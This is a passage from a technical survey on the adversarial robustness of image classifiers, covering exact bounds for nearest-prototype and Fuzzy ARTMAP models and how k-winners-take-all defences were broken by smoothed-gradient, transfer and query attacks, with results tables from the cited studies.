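With more than two prototypes, the nearest plane may not be a real boundary. Where the input would cross it, another prototype of the right class may be closer still. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, therefore take each wrong prototype wⱼ in turn and look for the image x closest to the original that satisfies

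‖x − wᵢ‖ ≥ ‖x − wⱼ‖ for every right prototype wᵢ

with all pixels between 0 and 1. The smallest of these distances, over all the wrong prototypes, is the exact smallest perturbation.

For a Euclidean classifier, ‖x‖² cancels, so every condition is linear in x. Finding the closest image is then a quadratic program if the change is measured by Euclidean length, and a linear program if it is measured by the largest change to a pixel. Standard solvers find the global optimum of both, whereas PGD can get stuck.

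One of Voráček and Hein's MNIST models has 4,000 prototypes, so each image could require 3,600 quadratic programs, one for each wrong prototype. To avoid most of them, they calculate the image's distance to the plane between each wrong prototype and the nearest right one. This distance is a lower limit on the change needed to make that wrong prototype the nearest, so they skip any prototype whose limit exceeds the smallest change found so far. If the closest point on the nearest plane also satisfies all the other conditions, the limit is exact. This settled about a third of the correctly classified images for Euclidean changes. The others needed 1.77 quadratic programs on average, and the whole calculation took about half a second per image.

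The triangle inequality gave a very loose bound for this model. It guaranteed an average safe radius of 0.39, while the exact average was 1.99. The limits computed from the planes and the pixel range averaged 1.96.

The difference also changes how robust a classifier appears. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann proved a robust accuracy of at least 34.4% for a Euclidean GLVQ model on MNIST, at a Euclidean budget of 1.58. Voráček and Hein calculated the exact figure for the same model as 67.1%. At the same budget, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier had an exact robust accuracy of 47.3%, and a model that Voráček and Hein trained to increase their own lower bounds reached 73.0%.

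### Scoring an attack against the truth

Exact answers are not available for every distance. If the classifier measures distance by the largest difference in any pixel (the infinity norm), the calculation is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known. But lower limits and attacks can still come close enough together to locate the truth. For one GLVQ model of this kind on MNIST, with 128 prototypes per class and a budget of 0.3 per pixel, there are four estimates of robust accuracy:

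| Method | What it gives | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis margin | lower limit | 79.42 |
| Voráček and Hein's limit | lower limit | 80.76 |
| AutoAttack | upper limit | 81.04 |
| PGD | upper limit | 83.61 |

The model's true robustness lies between 80.76% and 81.04%, so the PGD attack that Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann ran overstated it by 2.6 to 2.9 percentage points. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, was off by less than 0.3 points. Voráček and Hein ran AutoAttack with the negative distance to each class's nearest prototype as that class's logit, so the other prototypes did not affect the loss.

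A likely reason for PGD's shortfall is that the distance is the largest pixel difference, which depends on a single pixel. The gradient of the distance to a given prototype is therefore zero at every other pixel. Each step can change only a handful of pixels, although a successful attack may have to change many.

AutoAttack also became less exact at a larger budget. At 0.4 per pixel, it left the same model with 62.94% accuracy, 1.65 points above the lower limit.

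### Learned distances and flat prototypes

Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues tested GLVQ and two variants on MNIST in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), before these exact results existed. Generalized matrix LVQ (GMLVQ) learns a matrix Ω along with its prototypes and measures distance as ‖Ω(x − w)‖, so it can give some combinations of pixels more weight than others. Generalized tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) turns each prototype into a flat 12-dimensional surface, which can cover common variations of a digit, and measures the distance from the input to that surface.

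They ran nine attacks with default settings, including FGSM, iterated gradient attacks and attacks that use only the model's outputs. The table gives accuracy after the best attack on each image, with a Euclidean budget of 1.5 or a per-pixel budget of 0.3. The last column gives the median Euclidean change needed to fool the model.

| Model | Prototypes per class | Unattacked (%) | Euclidean 1.5 (%) | Per pixel 0.3 (%) | Median change |
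|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | – | 99 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Adversarially trained network | – | 99 | 52 | 93 | 1.5 |
| GLVQ | 1 | 83 | 49 | 2 | 1.5 |
| GLVQ | 128 | 95 | 68 | 5 | 2.1 |
| GMLVQ | 1 | 88 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| GMLVQ | 49 | 93 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| GTLVQ | 1 | 95 | 68 | 3 | 2.1 |
| GTLVQ | 10 | 97 | 77 | 4 | 2.2 |

GLVQ and GTLVQ were robust to adversarial changes measured by Euclidean distance, without adversarial training. Many of the altered images they misclassified looked like blends of two digits. GMLVQ was the least robust, even though it classified unaltered digits more accurately than GLVQ when each had one prototype per class.

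The triangle inequality explains this. GMLVQ's margin is a distance measured after multiplying by Ω. If Ω stretches some direction tenfold, a margin of 1 guarantees safety only against pixel changes of up to 0.1. GTLVQ avoids this problem because moving an image by r changes its distance to a flat surface by at most r. Saralajew and colleagues also suspect that GMLVQ tends to collapse dimensions during training, which distorts distances further.

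The attacks on GLVQ seem to have been reasonably strong. Iterated gradient steps fooled the 128-prototype model with a median change of 2.1, while an attack that used only the output label needed 3.2. For the adversarially trained network, the gradient attack needed 4.9 and the label-only attack 1.5, which is a sign of gradient masking. For a similar GLVQ model with 256 prototypes per class, Voráček and Hein computed an exact accuracy of 69.7% at the same Euclidean budget, close to the 68% in the table.

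GLVQ's 5% under per-pixel changes depends heavily on the choice of distance. The GLVQ model that measures distance by the largest pixel difference has a guaranteed accuracy of 80.76% at the same budget.

The training loss also affects robustness. Robust soft LVQ sums exp(−d²) by class, as the soft-min attack on nearest neighbours does, but it predicts from these sums and trains with cross-entropy. In tests by Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, it classified 98.3% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly, but none after a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. They point out that its loss, unlike GLVQ's, does not maximise the hypothesis margin.

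### Prototypes behind a deep network

A GLVQ model in the 2020 tests compared raw pixels and misclassified 59% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. A common remedy, similar to DkNN's, is to pass each image through a neural network φ and compare the result with prototypes in the network's output space. This brings back GMLVQ's problem in a worse form, because a network may stretch small changes by an unknown factor.

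Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, try to limit how much φ stretches distances. They rely on a theorem. If φ never increases a distance from x by more than a factor L, and the prototype classifier is safe up to a radius r around φ(x), then the complete model is safe up to r/L around x. This holds because an input change of at most r/L moves φ(x) by at most L · r/L = r.

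To keep L small, they add Gaussian noise to each training image x to make a neighbour y, and penalise the network by

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖² − L²‖x − y‖²)

with L = 0.032. They train the network with this penalty and an ordinary linear output layer, then freeze it and fit one GLVQ prototype per class. The prototypes remain images, which the network embeds in the same way as the inputs. For comparison, they keep the original linear layer as a second classifier, fit a support vector machine on the same frozen network as a third, and repeat everything without the penalty.

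The attacks on the prototype models maximised the GLVQ loss, and those on the other models maximised cross-entropy. The attack loss left out the stretching penalty, which the model does not use to classify inputs. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen had included the penalty by mistake in preliminary experiments with L = 1, which weakened the attack and made the model look much more robust than it was.

On MNIST, the GLVQ model with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.20 per pixel, while all the models without the penalty fell almost to zero. The GLVQ model with the penalty kept about 81% under FGSM, so the single-step attack missed many adversarial examples. An earlier conference paper by Khalid and Paaßen, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, had used only FGSM. The penalty's benefit was less consistent on photographs.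 On CIFAR-10, an attack that searches for the smallest Euclidean change found changes averaging 0.194 both with and without the penalty.

The 52.9% is empirical rather than certified, because training discourages stretching but does not rule it out. At the chosen setting, 25% of the sampled MNIST pairs and 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs still violated the limit. The average stretch on MNIST was 0.028, slightly below L, but that average is over random directions, whereas an attacker picks the worst one. In 784 dimensions, random noise has only a small component in any particular direction, so a linear map that preserved length in one direction and erased all the others would also have an average stretch of about 0.028, although its true L is 1. If the real network were like that, the guaranteed radius would be about 30 times smaller than r/0.032.

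The attack may also have missed adversarial examples. Khan and colleagues started PGD from only one random point per image and name AutoAttack as a stronger test for future work. The GLVQ loss can move PGD in the wrong direction, as in the one-dimensional example, so using the plain difference of squared distances as the loss might have lowered the accuracy further.

On digits, the GLVQ classifier with the largest-pixel distance is much simpler than the deep model but has higher guaranteed accuracy, 80.76% at a budget of 0.3. It classifies fewer unaltered digits correctly, 96.3% compared with the deep model's 98.1%.

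### A bound for Fuzzy ARTMAP

Fuzzy ARTMAP has a similar guarantee. It follows from the model's definitions and is not a result from Cairns and colleagues, who report robustness only as accuracy under attack.

Given the slopes of the choice values, changing every pixel by ε changes the choice value of category j by at most εd/(α + |wⱼ|). The vigilance test keeps |wⱼ| at or above ρd for every category. No choice value can therefore move by more than ε/ρ. The winner can fall by that much while a rival rises by the same amount, so the label is safe if the winner leads the best category of every other class by more than

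2ε/ρ

For a model that predicts by competition alone, without a vigilance test, the necessary lead is 0.111 at ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.9.

The bound is crude because it assumes that every pixel can help the attacker twice, by lowering the winner and raising the rival. For two categories that each store a single image, a pixel with the same value in both cannot affect the gap at all. In general, if the stored values are aᵢ and bᵢ, a budget of ε can change the gap between the two choice values by at most

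(2/d) · Σᵢ min(ε, |aᵢ − bᵢ|)

If two stored digits differ in only a quarter of their pixels, a lead of 0.025 between them is enough at ε = 0.05.

In the two-category example from the WB-Softmax attack, the stored images are (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.5), and the input (0.45, 0.5) has a lead of 0.05. The crude bound with ρ = 0.6 guarantees safety only for budgets below 0.015. The refined bound gives 0.05, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

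When every category is a single image, the model is a nearest-prototype classifier with L1 distance, and an exact answer is also possible. Voráček and Hein prove that the smallest per-pixel change that alters the label of such a classifier can be found in polynomial time. One way to test a given budget ε is to take each wrong stored image in turn and move every pixel of the input towards it by ε, stopping if the pixel reaches the stored value. Each move reduces the distance to the wrong image by the full amount moved, and cannot reduce the distance to any right image by more than that. The result is therefore the best possible attack in favour of that wrong image, against all the right images at once. If none of these candidates changes the label or produces a tie, no change within the budget can.

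A comparison with the nearest image from the right class is enough to rule out most candidates. Doing this for all 56,000 categories would take about as much computation as a few steps of the WB-Softmax attack. For the few thousand MNIST categories that contain more than one image, the slopes differ by up to about a tenth and the test is no longer exact, but any candidate that fools the model is still a real adversarial example.

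Such a test would be most useful at large budgets. At ε = 0.30, the WB-Softmax attack leaves an undefended MNIST model with 31.7% accuracy on images it had classified correctly. The crude bound can't show whether the images that survive the attack are robust, because it would require a lead of 0.67, and handwritten digits on a black background never differ by that much per pixel on average. The candidate test could determine this for nearly all of them.

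## Competition inside the network: k-winners-take-all layers

The competition in a k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network takes place in the hidden layers, unlike in the classifiers described so far, and it makes the logits change discontinuously as the input changes. Softening the final choice, as WB-Softmax does, gains nothing here because the ordinary cross-entropy loss already softens it.

### Jumps in the logits

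Xiao and colleagues replace every ReLU in a network with a function that acts on a whole layer at once. If y holds the layer's N outputs, then

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest entries of y, and 0 otherwise

Layers differ in size, so the whole network shares a fixed sparsity ratio γ, and k for a layer of N units is γN, rounded down. In a convolutional layer, units from all channels and positions compete together. In the reported tests, robust accuracy peaked at around γ = 0.1, where nine units in ten output zero.

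Suppose a layer has three units and k = 2, and the next layer computes a score from them with weights 1, 2 and −1.

| Unit outputs | Score with k-WTA | Score with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.59 | 2.1 | 1.51 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.61 | 0.29 | 1.49 |

When the third unit rises by 0.02, it overtakes the second, and its contribution of −0.61 replaces the second unit's contribution of 1.2. The gradient in the first row doesn't reflect this change, because the third unit is a loser there and the k-WTA score has zero slope with respect to it. The ReLU score has slope −1.

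In general, if unit j displaces unit i when both have the value y\*, the next layer's input jumps by

(Wⱼ − Wᵢ) · y\*

where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the two units' outgoing weights. A ReLU also switches units on and off, but it does so when their value is zero, so nothing is lost at the switch and the result is only a kink. In a k-WTA layer y\* is the k-th largest output, which is higher when k is small. If the outputs followed a standard normal distribution, y\* would be about 0.84 at γ = 0.2 and 1.28 at γ = 0.1, so the sparser network would have jumps about half as large again.

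### The argument for the defence

Xiao and colleagues argue first that the jumps are dense, meaning that almost any small change to an image crosses some of them. Their theorem concerns one layer of l units with random Gaussian weights and no bias, applied to an input x with m values. Multiplying x by a positive constant leaves the winners unchanged, so the theorem measures how far an altered input x′ has moved sideways, as a fraction of the length of x. Let β be the square of that fraction. If l is at least of the order of

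(m / γβ) · log(m / γβ)

then, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, the set of winners changes for every x′ that has moved that far or further.

The theorem is of little use for a network of realistic size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing every value of a mid-grey image by 8/255 moves the image by about 6% of its length, so β is about 0.004. With γ = 0.1, the formula requires more than 100 million units, even if the constant it leaves out is as small as 1. The requirement is so large because the theorem covers every possible x′ at once. For a single x′, a lemma in the proof shows that the chance of keeping the same winners falls exponentially with β · γ · l, so the requirement is much easier to satisfy.

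A plot by Tramèr and colleagues gives better evidence that the jumps are dense. They moved an image in a random direction and recorded the lead of the true class's logit over the next-highest one. The lead stayed roughly level, jumped to another value, and stayed level again, all within a 0.1% change to the input.

The second part of the argument concerns the attacker's obvious workaround, BPDA, which replaces the derivative of the hard layer with that of a smooth function. Xiao and colleagues knew of no smooth approximation to a k-WTA network. Even if one existed for a single layer, they argue, the attacker would have to apply it in every layer, and the errors would build up so quickly that any attack based on an estimated gradient would fail. They also distinguish their method from defences that add randomness to a network, whose gradients an attacker can recover by averaging over several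 runs. A k-WTA network always gives the same output for a given input, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a run.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a network this jagged can still be trained because its loss is much smoother as a function of the weights than as a function of the input. In a sufficiently wide layer, different training images have almost separate sets of winners, so a small update to the weights changes the winners for only a few images, and the jumps nearly vanish in the total loss. Very sparse networks still learn slowly, so for ordinary training at γ = 0.1, they started with a ratio of 0.2 and lowered it by 0.005 every two passes through the data.

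They tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD and three other white-box attacks, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The table gives accuracy under the strongest of these attacks and, for the two k-WTA networks, under the later attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

| Activation | Training | Unattacked (%) | Xiao and colleagues' attacks (%) | Tramèr and colleagues' attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
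| ReLU | ordinary | 92.9 | 0.0 | – |
| k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | ordinary | 89.3 | 13.1 | 0 |
| ReLU | adversarial | 83.5 | 43.6 | – |
| k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | adversarial | 78.9 | 50.7 | 0.16 |

Tramèr and colleagues give the original claim for the last network as 50.0%, slightly below the figure that Xiao and colleagues printed.

### Measuring the slope over a longer distance

Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They concluded that the attack needed to measure the slope over an area wider than one plateau.

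Let L be the cross-entropy loss and δ random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The attacker replaces L with its average over the noise,

L̃(x) = E[ L(x + δ) ]

This is a surrogate loss, and it has a gradient everywhere, even where L jumps. When x moves slightly, a few more of the noisy copies land on the far side of each jump, so the average changes gradually. Its gradient is

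∇L̃(x) = E[ δ · (L(x + δ) − L(x − δ)) ] / 2σ²

which requires only values of the loss and no derivatives. For each random δ, the attacker compares the loss on opposite sides of x. If the loss is higher at x + δ, the pair pushes the estimate towards δ, and the push is stronger when the difference is larger. This is a finite-difference estimate, like the one Tramèr and colleagues suggest for a network with rounded logits.

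They took 100 steps with 20,000 perturbations per step and σ = 8/255, for a total of two million noisy copies of each image. Because σ equals the budget, a typical noisy copy is about as far from x in Euclidean distance as the furthest corner of the permitted region. The slope therefore describes how the loss changes over distances similar to those the attack will travel.

The smoothed loss is high where the network misclassifies most of the surrounding images, so it can be high even when the network classifies the image at the centre correctly. The loss is therefore not consistent with the label, and the attacker has to check each candidate on the real network. This mattered little in practice, since the attack fooled the ordinarily trained network on every image.

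The result also counters the argument about accumulating errors, which depends on the attacker having to approximate the network layer by layer. Averaging leaves every layer unchanged and smooths the loss once, after the whole network has run, so approximation errors cannot build up from layer to layer. The network itself doesn't need to be random, because the attacker supplies the randomness by perturbing the input.

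The adversarially trained k-WTA network had 0.16% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.6% for its ReLU counterpart, although the two networks faced different attacks. Part of the reason may be that the jumps prevented the attack used in training, eight steps of PGD, from finding harmful changes, so the network never learned to resist them. Tramèr and colleagues saw this pattern in several defences. They also suspect that the fluctuations themselves create adversarial examples where an ordinary network would be confidently right.

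### Finite differences or averaged gradients

Tramèr and colleagues describe the calculation they ran inconsistently. In the long version of their paper, they print a formula that sums the gradients ∇L(x + δ) and ∇L(x − δ) over all the pairs. But they call the attack black-box in the text of that version, and in the conference version they say that they estimated smoothed gradients "via finite-differences".

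Later work also classifies the attack in different ways. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists it among white-box attacks and describes it as a special averaging technique. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, by Yao, Bielik and colleagues, calls it NES (natural evolution strategies), a method that uses only the model's outputs. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, adapts the attack and likewise computes finite differences from queries.

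The printed formula multiplies the sum by 2/(σM), where M is the number of perturbations. A finite difference must be divided by σ to turn a change in loss into a slope, but an average of gradients doesn't need this division. Most likely the attack used finite differences and the formula is a misprint.

This would hardly matter for a continuous loss, because the two calculations have the same average, but for a k-WTA network they can give opposite directions. Suppose the loss along a line falls with slope −1 within each interval of length 0.01, then jumps up by 0.03 at the end of the interval. It falls by 0.01 and gains 0.03, a net rise of 0.02 per interval, so its average slope is 2.

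Ordinary PGD measures a slope of −1 and moves left, which is the wrong direction. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 nearby points doesn't help, because the slope is −1 at all of them. A finite difference between x − 0.03 and x + 0.03 spans six intervals, over which the loss rises by 0.12. Dividing by the distance of 0.06 gives the correct slope of 2. The jumps account for the difference of 3 between the two slopes, because they add 0.03 to the loss for every 0.01 of distance.

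Averaged gradients still give some useful information on a real network. Each gradient in the average gives the effect of changing the pixels while the current winners stay fixed, and averaging shows which of those effects persist across many sets of winners. But the average leaves out how the pixels affect which units win.

Finite differences include that effect but require many more samples. A gradient gives the slope for all 3,072 values of an image at once, whereas a pair of loss values gives the slope in only one random direction. If the loss were a tilted plane at the scale of the noise, an estimate from n pairs in d dimensions would have a cosine of about

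1 / √(1 + d/n)

with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The 10,000 pairs of Tramèr and colleagues would give about 0.87. Eight pairs would give 0.05, which is barely better than a random direction. On a jagged loss, both estimates would be worse.

### Sixteen samples instead of 20,000

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, tried the calculation that needs less compute. They named their attack WT-PGD after the Weierstrass transform, which averages a function over Gaussian noise. At each step, the attack draws 16 noisy copies of the current image, computes the gradient at each, and moves in the direction of the average. The noise must be large enough to smooth the loss but small enough that the copies still resemble the image.

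The table gives the robust accuracy of k-WTA networks at a budget of 8/255, with and without the averaging.

| Network and dataset | PGD, 10 steps (%) | WT-PGD, 10 steps (%) | PGD, 100 steps (%) | WT-PGD, 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 58.0 | 33.1 | 48.2 | 30.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 44.3 | 24.1 | 37.5 | 15.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 60.2 | 46.1 | 51.3 | 34.4 |
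| Wide ResNet, Imagenette | 55.7 | 33.6 | 52.0 | 28.3 |

Ten steps of WT-PGD left lower accuracy than the longer PGD attack in every row. They used 160 gradients, not many more than PGD's 100, so extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

Still, 30.7% on CIFAR-10 is far above 0.16%. The small number of samples, the missing contribution of the jumps, or differences between the networks could explain the gap, and no published comparison separates these causes. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that their attack hardly improved beyond 16 samples, but they tested randomised networks, not k-WTA. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues averaged over 2,000 samples and made other fixes, which cut a k-WTA network's accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images from 67% to 9%, so a larger sample may well help.

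Eustratiadis and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from using a limited number of samples. The bound assumes the network is Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A k-WTA network breaks this condition at every jump, so the bound does not apply.

### Attacks that do without averaging

Attacks can also fool a k-WTA network without averaging. Yao and colleagues built a program that searches for a good attack by combining known algorithms, settings, loss functions and BPDA-style changes to the network. On an adversarially trained k-WTA network at 8/255, they removed NES from the search to test whether it was needed. The program still found a sequence of attacks that left 2.31% accuracy, close to the 0.16% of Tramèr and colleagues. AutoAttack, a standard tool, left 5.40%, so it also removes most of the robustness that Xiao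 and colleagues had reported.

That tool is not dependable on these networks, however. Yao and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained k-WTA network with half the budget, 4/255. AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy, and their own search, which normally allows each attack at most three seconds per image, left 63.56%. When they raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%, so the usual limit had led them to overestimate the network's robust accuracy by about 46 percentage points. The longer search took 38 hours, compared with under two hours for the shorter one.

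### Smoothing the layers themselves

Tramèr and colleagues ended by asking readers whether there is a smooth approximation of k-WTA that lets ordinary gradient descent succeed. Such an approximation would remove the need for thousands of samples per step.

The simplest candidate runs the real layer forwards and ignores the competition on the backward pass, as if every unit had won. In the three-unit example, this gives the third unit a slope of −1, which has the correct sign, since raising that unit lowers the score. But the sign is correct only because the third unit's weight happens to be negative. If the weight were +1, the slope would be +1, even though overtaking the second unit would still lower the score, by (2 − 1) × 0.6 = 0.6.

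A soft version of the selection does better. The differentiable top-k operators that could smooth a nearest-neighbour vote give each unit a membership mⱼ between 0 and 1, with the memberships adding up to k. The score becomes the sum of Wⱼmⱼyⱼ. Near the swap, raising the third unit increases its membership and lowers the second unit's by the same amount, which adds

(W₃y₃ − W₂y₂) · m₃′

to the slope, where m₃′ is the rate at which the third unit's membership grows. With the values from the example, the bracket is −0.59 − 1.2 = −1.79, almost exactly the jump of −1.8. The soft selection spreads the jump over a range of values, so that the attacker's gradient includes it before it happens.

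Xiao and colleagues' objection has some force here, because the attacker would need a soft selection in every layer. With BPDA the forward pass still uses the real layers, so errors don't build up in the values, but the backward pass multiplies one approximate derivative by the next. The softness also has to suit the distance the attack will travel. If the selection is too sharp, the gradient includes only swaps that are about to happen, and if it is too soft, the layer no longer resembles the real one. The success of averaging doesn't establish how well this works, so it has to be tested by experiment.

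The search by Yao and colleagues is only slightly relevant here. Their program could replace a layer's backward pass with the identity function or with a small network trained to imitate the layer, but they credit the improvement on k-WTA to better loss functions, not to these replacements.

Tramèr and colleagues also ask whether adversarial examples for a less sparse k-WTA network would work on a sparser one. This would be a transfer attack, with the less sparse network as the substitute model. The less sparse network is a plausible substitute because the plots by Xiao and colleagues show the loss surface becoming smoother as γ grows.

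### Competition in small groups

Local winner-take-all (LWTA) layers divide their units into small groups and pass on only the largest output in each group. Xiao and colleagues trace them to work from 2013 that aimed to prevent catastrophic forgetting, which adaptive resonance theory also addresses. Max-pooling also takes the largest value in a group, but it passes on only the value, so it makes no difference which unit wins a tie. An LWTA layer keeps the winner in its own position, with its own outgoing weights, so a change of winner causes the same kind of jump as in k-WTA.

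Xiao and colleagues compared LWTA and k-WTA on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. At a ratio of 0.1, an ordinarily trained LWTA network kept 3.7% accuracy under attack, against 13.1% for k-WTA. With adversarial training, accuracy was 46.6% for LWTA and 50.7% for k-WTA. LWTA was also less accurate on unaltered images, by 6.5 percentage points with ordinary training and 7.5 with adversarial training. They conclude that k-WTA is the better defence. But none of their attacks averaged over nearby images, and k-WTA's accuracy fell to almost nothing under an attack that did, so the comparison may show only which design disrupts plain gradients more.

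A designer can also make the competition random, so that each unit wins its group with a probability given by a softmax over the group's values. The probabilities vary smoothly with the input, so the average loss over many draws has no jumps. The usual attack on a randomised network is expectation over transformation (EoT), which runs the network several times on the same image and averages the gradients. EoT, as Tramèr and colleagues write it, assumes that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. This equality holds when the randomness is independent of the input, as with added noise, but here the input affects which unit is likely to win.

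Suppose a group has two units, and the loss is 0.2 if the first wins and 1.2 if the second wins. Changing one pixel lowers the first unit's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5, which raises the average loss from 0.6 to 0.7. If the pixel has no other effect, the gradient with the winner held fixed is zero in every draw, so the EoT average is also zero. EoT therefore leaves out the input's effect on the competition, just as averaged gradients do for k-WTA. A white-box attacker can include this effect by differentiating the winning probabilities or by using finite differences of the average loss.

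Averaging over the network's randomness also differs from averaging over nearby images. EoT gives a better estimate of the gradient at one point, but that gradient may still poorly predict the loss a short distance away. Eustratiadis and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging on four randomised defences, which all add noise to the network rather than draw winners at random. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step attacks, with 16 samples for each kind of averaging.

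| Averaging over | Parametric Noise Injection (%) | Learn2Perturb (%) | SE-SNN (%) | Weight-Covariance Alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.6 | 58.9 | 46.6 | 72.0 |
| Network's randomness | 49.1 | 54.4 | 39.5 | 58.4 |
| Nearby images | 48.7 | 55.0 | 39.7 | 61.1 |
| Both | 34.8 | 47.2 | 21.3 | 53.3 |

The combination was the strongest attack on every network, but it used 256 gradients per step, while either kind alone used 16. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that 32 samples of one kind could not match it, but they did not try 256, so the extra computation may explain part of the advantage.

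Yao and colleagues used AutoAttack's version for randomised models as their baseline on two networks that rotate each image at random before classifying it. Their search found attacks that lowered accuracy by 7.5 and 8.8 percentage points more than this baseline did. For a network with randomly drawn winners, a high score under AutoAttack would therefore be weak evidence of robustness unless the evaluation also accounted for how the input affects the draw.

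Random winners also make accuracy harder to measure. Tramèr and colleagues found that another randomised classifier mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. Drawing more random samples for each prediction fixes this but slows the classifier.

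## Adaptive and transfer attacks on the same models

Cairns and colleagues ran transfer attacks, WB-Softmax and a query attack called Square on the same undefended Fuzzy ARTMAP models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at a budget of 0.35 and a vigilance of 0.9.

| Attack | USPS | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST-Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WB-Softmax | 100 | 89 | 100 | 96 |
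| Transfer from a plain convolutional network | 97 | 18 | 41 | 12 |
| Transfer from a Lipschitz-regularised network | 98 | 19 | 84 | 26 |
| Square | 64 | 28 | 61 | 80 |

Each figure comes from 1,000 correctly classified test images and has a margin of error of up to three percentage points. The one-point differences between the two substitutes on USPS and MNIST are therefore too small to be meaningful.

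WB-Softmax had the highest success rate on every dataset, but its lead over the best of the other attacks ranged from 2 points on USPS to 61 on MNIST. Using only the plain transfer attack would have given an estimated robust accuracy of 88% on EMNIST-Letters, whereas WB-Softmax shows that it is at most 4%. On USPS, the estimate from the plain transfer attack would have been nearly correct.

### The substitutes and the query attack

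The plain substitute is a small network with two convolutional blocks and a fully connected output layer. Cairns and colleagues trained one on each dataset, using the target's training images and their true labels. They then ran 20 steps of PGD on the substitute, with the same step size as the WB-Softmax attack, and tested the resulting images on Fuzzy ARTMAP. The attacker in this test never queries the target while preparing the attack.

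The second substitute is trained with a penalty on the size of the gradient, a method that Wu, Luo and Wunsch published in 2024. The penalty makes the network's loss change more smoothly with the input. A smoother network should have fewer gradient features specific to it, so its adversarial examples should fool other models more often. Cairns and colleagues tried four penalty weights between 500 and 2,500 and found little difference between them.

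Square, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a random-search attack that uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels by as much as the perturbation budget allows, queries the target, and keeps the change only if the scores move towards a wrong class. AutoAttack includes it as one of its four attacks. Cairns and colleagues allowed 5,000 queries per image, 250 times the 20 model evaluations that WB-Softmax needs.

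Square normally requires class scores, but Fuzzy ARTMAP outputs only a label. The highest choice value in each class would make a suitable score, though Cairns and colleagues don't say what they used. If Square received only labels, queries would provide no useful information until the label changed, and its success rates might reflect that limitation more than the model's robustness.

### The cost of a mismatched gradient

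A transfer attack fails when the substitute's gradient points in a direction that has little effect on the target. In Fuzzy ARTMAP, suppose two stored images compete, one of the right class and one of a wrong class, and they differ in m of the d pixels. Suppose also that the input's values at those m pixels stay between the two stored values throughout the attack. A white-box attacker moves all m pixels towards the wrong image by ε, which reduces the right category's lead by 2εm/d.

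A substitute's gradient has the correct sign at only some of these pixels. Let p be that fraction. Every pixel that moves the wrong way cancels the effect of one that moves the right way, so the lead falls by only

(2εm/d) · (2p − 1)

For two MNIST digits that differ in 200 of 784 pixels, and a budget of 0.35, the result is:

| Pixels with the correct sign (p) | Reduction in the lead | Budget needed, relative to white-box |
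|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.179 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.143 | 1.25 |
| 75% | 0.089 | 2 |
| 60% | 0.036 | 5 |
| 50% | 0 | no budget is enough |

A transfer attack on an image with a lead of 0.05 would succeed if the substitute is correct for about three quarters of the pixels but fail if it is correct for about 60% of them, even though both substitutes could be excellent classifiers.

The measured results fit this explanation. The undefended USPS and Fashion-MNIST models are about equally fragile under WB-Softmax, yet the plain substitute's attacks succeeded on 97% of USPS images and 41% of Fashion-MNIST images, so the target's fragility can't explain the difference. Changing only the substitute raised the Fashion-MNIST rate from 41% to 84%, which suggests that the plain network's gradients had been pointing in the wrong direction. The same change raised the MNIST rate by only one percentage point, so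 smoothness alone doesn't guarantee a better direction. Comparing the signs of the substitute's gradient with those of the WB-Softmax gradient would test the explanation directly, but Cairns and colleagues don't report this comparison.

A query attack avoids the mismatch because it keeps only changes that work on the target itself. This is probably why Square succeeded on 80% of EMNIST-Letters images, while the better transfer attack succeeded on 26%. However, a query attack has to find useful changes by chance. On USPS, where both substitutes gave a good direction, 5,000 random trials did much worse than 20 steps of PGD on either substitute.

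Fuzzy ARTMAP can still be vulnerable to an attacker who lacks its parameters, even though transfer attacks fool it less often than WB-Softmax does. On three of the four datasets, at least one of the other attacks fooled the model on at least 80% of images. On MNIST, the best of them reached only 28%. The attacks may also succeed on different images. The published totals show only that WB-Softmax, Square or both fooled the model on 89% to 100% of MNIST images.

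### A substitute built like the target

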